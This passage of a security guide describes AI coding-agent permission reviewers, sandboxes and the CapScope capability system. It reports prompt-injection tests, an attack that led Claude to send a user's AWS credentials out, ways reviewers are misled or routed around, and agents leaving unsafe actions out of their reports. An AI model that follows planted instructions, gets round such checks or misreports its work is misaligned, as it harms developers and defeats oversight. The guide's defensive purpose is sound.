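The developer can also set limits in the chat, such as "don't use sudo". The classifier then blocks matching commands until the developer lifts the limit. But it rereads the conversation each time it checks a command, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message, whereas a saved rule would still apply.

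#### When a person has to decide

When auto mode blocks an action, the job usually continues. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, and the developer can review blocked actions and allow a retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows ordinary permission prompts again. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated run, the action doesn't go ahead, but the agent keeps working.

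### Published error rates

Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error counted | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Bad action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Bad action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

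The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary setup work, because the agent in those cases was trying to help and did too much. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't approved overwriting the project's history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

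#### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that misses across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but the second set is better evidence because the combined figure includes attacks used to improve the classifier.

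Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested indirect prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the work but didn't see the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times per setup, for 720 attempts per setup.

| Model and harness | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
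| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

We can learn very little about auto mode from the zero success rates, because Claude resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even 720 failed attacks don't rule out a weakness, because they come from only 72 scenarios. The Codex results are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, since OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate by about 70%.

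The comparison between companies is less clear. The tests ran in July on the then-current version of Codex, but OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs built the browser tools for both harnesses, and these tools lacked the protections in either company's own browser extension. However, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which doesn't suggest that the attacks favored Anthropic.

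Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real projects favored auto mode at every level of severity the company tested. But that comparison wasn't a study of installs, and neither was the experiment in which testers missed most dangerous commands.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review is narrower in scope, examining only requests to go beyond the sandbox where Codex runs commands by default. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of those refusals, so only 3 actions led to a question for the user, compared with 720 if a person had reviewed each request.

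Setup commands reach this reviewer more often than that sample suggests. The default sandbox blocks network access, so even ordinary package downloads need approval. Auto-review doesn't examine commands that stay inside the sandbox, no matter how much they harm the project's files.

OpenAI's reviewer differs from Claude Code's mainly in what it can see. Its transcript includes relevant tool results, and it can run its own read-only checks. It may therefore be able to tell whether an install command came from the README and whether the README is an ordinary install guide. But malicious text in the same README can also reach the reviewer.

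Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did too much, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included injections that tried to delete or change data, the refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2%, partly because the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the actions it allowed weren't serious. These rates don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's reviewer is better, because the companies used different test cases.

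Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, which is good evidence that it seldom blocks requests users would allow. But users also approve some bad commands, so some of its refusals may have been correct.

OpenAI's version also stops more abruptly than Anthropic's, ending the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again. OpenAI warns that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

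### When the user has asked the agent to follow the document

Neither company describes a test in which the user told the agent to follow the document that contained the harmful step. With such a request, the planted text contrasts much less with the user's words, so a reviewer has less evidence of an attack.

Anthropic writes of auto mode that "General requests don't count as explicit intent", so a request to follow a guide shouldn't clear a block on running a downloaded script. But the classifier's most common mistake in Anthropic's own tests was to read too much consent into a vague request, and "set up this project" is very vague. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automatic permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

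A developer can make the reviewer's job easier by telling the agent what result they want instead of pointing it to a document. "Install the packages in the lock file and start the site, without changing anything outside this folder" is nearly as quick to type as "follow the README". If Footpath's guide then leads the agent to edit `~/.profile` or join the `docker` group, the reviewer can compare the command with a clear instruction.

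## Confining the setup run and checking it afterwards

An agent told not to change anything outside the project folder may still do so, and a reviewer may miss it. With a sandbox, the operating system enforces that limit on each process while it runs, even if nobody read the command or a script does more than its name suggests.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and persuaded the employee to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but its setup steps included sending the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts, though this figure comes from one prompt and isn't a general rate. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the user had pasted in the instructions.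 Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. A developer who tells an agent to follow a README makes its steps part of the request, much as the employee did by pasting the prompt.

### What the operating system enforces

Claude Code and Codex both restrict commands with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and with bubblewrap on Linux. A command can write only to certain folders, and every process it starts has the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives package managers as an example, so an install script that a package manager starts is confined too.

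To limit network access on Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a separate network namespace with no connection to the laptop's network. The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it checks where a command connects but not what it sends.

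File limits and network limits depend on each other. A command that can read SSH keys and reach any server can send the keys away without changing any files. If a command has no network access but can write anywhere, it can add code to a startup file, and a later program will run that code with full network access.

Running the setup under a separate user account without administrator rights is an older and simpler measure. That account can't open the developer's private SSH keys, but it can still read anything that is open to all users and can normally use the network, so this measure works best alongside other limits.

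A container gives a process its own file system, and often its own network, but shares the laptop's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the strongest separation. But a virtual machine takes longer to start, and security software on the laptop can't monitor what happens inside it.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine also confines its file tools, hooks and local tool servers.

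### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The table compares local sessions on macOS and Linux. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The entries for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, come from Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | October 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for shell commands that can work in it |
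| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder, once the sandbox is on | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder and temporary folders |
| What they can read | The whole computer, except certain folders | Files outside the project too, unless a profile denies them | Files outside the project too, except protected ones |
| Network | No hosts until someone or something approves them | Off | A built-in list of package servers and developer sites |
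| When a command needs more | Possible retry outside the sandbox, subject to the permission mode and saved rules | The developer decides | A classifier decides |

Claude Code has the weakest default, because the developer has to turn the sandbox on. Codex has the strictest network default. Cursor's network default is the most convenient for installing packages, but its allowlist has nearly 100 entries, including `github.com`. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can also read `~/.ssh` by default. That combination is too permissive for a stranger's project. Since October, Cursor has offered a stricter setting that asks before the agent reads files outside the project and hides the SSH keys from sandboxed commands.

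Zed, another code editor, now also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. The terminal can't write outside the project or use the network unless the developer changes the rules.

#### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Anthropic introduced its sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and later reported that permission prompts had fallen by 84%. That was before auto mode became the default on most plans, so a developer who turns on the sandbox today probably won't see the same drop.

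Newer figures measure different things. Cursor reported in February 2026, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Trębacz and colleagues found a much larger drop for Codex, but it came from adding Auto-review to the sandbox. None of these figures is specific to setup jobs, which cross the sandbox's limits much more often than ordinary coding does.

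### Why setup is hard to confine

A setup job usually needs to download packages and may need system libraries or a database in a container, while a bug fix may need nothing outside the project folder. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and says that anything requiring network or host access breaks isolation.

Codex's cloud version first installs dependencies with network access, then runs the agent, which is offline by default. Any secrets the developer has configured are available during setup and removed before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from a malicious package, whose install code runs while both the secrets and the network are available. The developer's laptop is safe because the job runs in a container on OpenAI's servers.

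Even installing a sandbox can involve a privileged command. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict a kernel feature that the sandboxing tool bubblewrap needs. Anthropic's solution is a security profile that exempts only bubblewrap. OpenAI gives a one-line `sudo` command that turns the restriction off for every program on the machine. The profile is the better choice, although the command is easier to paste.

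### Ordinary choices that weaken a sandbox

#### Shared folders and credentials

Sharing the home folder with a container is convenient because the agent's tools find their usual settings. It also exposes the developer's keys to the container and, if the folder is writable, lets the container change the startup files. Smaller exceptions can also add risk. OpenAI (2026) says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that its own configuration makes all of `~/development` writable. That suits work across several projects, but an install script in one could change the others.

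A container meant to hold only the project can also hold the agent's credentials. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is safer. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy inserts the token only in requests to approved servers. The developer has to set this up, because Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect. Docker offers sandboxes that don't load the agent's settings from the developer's home folder. When Cursor runs in one, its login also stays on the host.

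#### Approved servers

Approving a server lets a program do anything that server permits. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file got Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The network filter allowed the upload, as designed, because the servers were on its approved list. Anthropic now also checks whose credentials each request to its servers carries. Most package servers and code-hosting sites also accept uploads, so a short list of approved servers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

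#### Docker and saved rules

Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may exclude them from it. Excluded commands run with the developer's full access. The developer could instead give the sandbox access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control the Docker daemon, but this effectively gives sandboxed commands access to the whole machine.

A saved permission rule can have a similar effect. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Many users have rules that allow any Python command. In Manual mode, if the sandbox stops a Python script, such a rule lets the script run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off.

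If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has set `failIfUnavailable`. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that inside containers, agents' own sandboxes may fall back silently or leave environment variables unprotected. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder and seeing whether the command fails.

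### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agent reads

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to every command in a job. CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, instead gives each sub-agent its own permissions and checks them before each tool call. It doesn't try to detect malicious text.

A capability in CapScope is a pair Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is an effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of a tool call's arguments. It covers a proposed call to tool *t* with arguments **a** if *t* has effect *e* and φ(**a**) is true. For example, a write capability for `src/` covers an edit to any file in that folder. A capability for `pytest`, which runs Python tests, doesn't cover a second command chained to it, because CapScope checks each part of a chain separately.

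Before the agent opens any files, CapScope gives a separate model call only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The call predicts which permissions the job needs, and ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed ceiling. When the main agent delegates work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope grants a capability with test φ′ only if the ceiling contains a capability for the same effect with a test φ such that φ′(**a**) implies φ(**a**) for every **a**. Delegation can therefore narrow a permission but never widen it. Instructions in a README can lead an agent to request more permissions, but they can't change the ceiling.

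#### Results and costs

The team tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with malicious instructions in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment or the output of the tests. A main agent directed three sub-agents, which ran the tests, edited the code and checked the result. All of them used the model qwen3.5-flash. Each setup had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Mean time |
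|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden commands and files | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked `sudo`, `curl` and access to SSH keys, among other things, but it barely helped because the attacks used ordinary actions within the project that the list allowed, such as editing a file. Blocking a few notorious commands may therefore make a developer no safer from this sort of attack.

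The model proposed the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs, and CapScope let it through in 3. CapScope didn't make the model less likely to propose it. The 3 successful attacks all began with AGENTS.md, and they succeeded when a sub-agent had broader permissions than it needed or when the malicious text influenced which permissions it received.

With CapScope, the agents completed just four fewer repairs than with no restrictions. Only two of its seven failures came from a ceiling that was too restrictive. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests found the right fix but wasn't allowed to make it, and the main agent didn't pass it to the sub-agent that was allowed to. The other three runs had passing tests but ran out of time. The slowdown was a bigger drawback than the lost repairs, as runs took more than twice as long on average. Part of the delay came from the model repeating requests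 that CapScope had refused, which a person could have stopped.

#### Would it work for setup?

Bouras and colleagues didn't test setup jobs, and their results probably wouldn't carry over fully. CapScope's largest gain came from separating the agent that read the malicious text from the one that could edit the code. In a setup job, the agent that reads the install guide usually runs the installs too. CapScope would also have to predict from file names alone that Footpath needs an image library. If the prediction was wrong, CapScope could prompt the developer to approve one more capability. That seems a sensible time to ask, but the team switched this option off for the tests.

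CapScope also checks commands only before they start and doesn't confine what they do afterward, so Bouras and colleagues write that a sandbox is still necessary.

### Footpath's guide in a sandbox

Suppose the developer runs Footpath's nine steps on a Linux laptop with Claude Code in Manual mode. The sandbox is on, commands cannot be retried outside it, and access to SSH keys and other credentials is blocked. The developer could instead run the whole agent in a disposable virtual machine with its own copy of the project. Footpath is invented, so the outcomes in the table are predictions from the documented rules.

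| Step | Command sandbox on the laptop | Disposable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virtual environment | Works | Works |
| 2. Locked packages | Works once the developer allows the package servers | Works if the network rules allow the package servers |
| 3. System library | Fails: system folders are read-only | Works, and changes only the virtual machine |
| 4. Vendor script | Downloads once the developer allows the server, but fails if it installs to the home folder | Works if the network rules allow the server |
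| 5. Extra index | Works once the developer allows the club's server | Works if the network rules allow the club's server |
| 6. Profile line | Fails: the file is outside the project | Works, and changes only the virtual machine |
| 7. Docker group | Fails: needs root, and Docker doesn't work in this sandbox | Works, with a Docker daemon inside the virtual machine |
| 8. Background service | Fails: needs root | Works, and ends with the virtual machine |
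| 9. Agent settings | Fails as a shell command: the settings file is protected | May work, so the developer should forbid it |

On the laptop, the agent can replace most of the failed steps with the alternatives from the original table. The developer has to approve a few servers. The agent's file-editing tool runs outside the sandbox, so the developer should refuse if the agent tries to use it to make the change in step 9.

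Running Footpath in the sandbox is harder than installing it. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, the address that programs use to reach others on the same machine. If one command starts the website, a later sandboxed command can't reach it, and neither can the developer's browser. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so Footpath can't reach a database in a container outside the sandbox either. The agent could start the website and test it within a single command, but the test wouldn't prove much without the database. Running Footpath outside the sandbox would solve these problems, but it would also give the map package's unchecked code the developer's full access.

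The virtual machine is therefore the better choice for Footpath. A person no longer has to decide on steps 3, 6, 7 and 8, because the changes disappear with the machine. The developer still has to decide which servers the machine can reach. The kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen recommends a similar arrangement, in which a fine-grained sandbox protects personal files and a disposable container around it allows `sudo` without a password. The agent should still start under an ordinary account, and Claude Code refuses to start as root when permission checks are off.

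If the virtual machine uses the project folder on the laptop instead of a copy, the new rule from step 9 would be in that shared folder. Claude Code could then apply the rule the next time the developer worked there outside the virtual machine.

### What to check after the run

Agents leave many of their unsafe actions out of their final answers, so the developer should check the machine as well as the final answer. It helps to save a list of installed packages and services and a copy of the startup files before the run. The expected results below are for Footpath on the laptop, using the less privileged alternatives.

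| What to check | Where to look on Linux | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Python packages | `pip list` in `.venv`, compared with the lock file | The locked packages, the map package and the image library |
| System packages | `/var/log/apt/history.log` | Nothing new |
| Startup files | `~/.profile`, `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc`, compared with the saved copies | No changes |
| Services and scheduled jobs | `systemctl list-unit-files --state=enabled`, the same with `--user`, and `crontab -l` | Nothing new |
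| Docker access | `getent group docker` | The developer isn't in the group |
| Agent settings and instructions | `~/.claude`, `~/.codex` and, in the project, `.claude`, `.codex`, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Only the servers that the developer chose to keep allowing |

The `--user` option matters because a program can register a service for the developer's account without root. `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` is also worth checking for new login keys, which can give somebody else lasting access.

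When Claude Code saves a permission rule in a project's local settings, it also configures git to ignore that file, so `git status` can look clean even after a "don't ask again" choice has permanently allowed a new server. The developer should check the file directly. Instruction files also need checking, because an agent reloads any malicious text in them each time it starts.

Anthropic advises developers to review every path that stayed writable during an unattended run. Linux users of its sandbox runtime, which confines the whole Claude Code process, should also review anything the session created. The runtime selects the files to protect at startup, so it doesn't protect the git hooks of a project that the agent downloads later.

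#### Reading the command log

The command log is the best place to look for a `sudo`, a retry outside the sandbox or an install that wasn't in the guide. Codex can export its approval decisions, tool results and network decisions if the developer turns this on before the run. OpenAI uses these logs to investigate security alerts, because an ordinary system log shows that a process started but not what the user had asked for. It makes sense to store the log where the agent can't change it.

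However, a log may record `make setup` but not the dozen commands it runs. Anthropic points out that if malicious text has led an agent to send data to an approved server, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

Copying a credential doesn't change it, so none of these checks can rule out theft. If unknown code could read a credential and reach the network, the developer should replace the credential, even if everything else looks normal.
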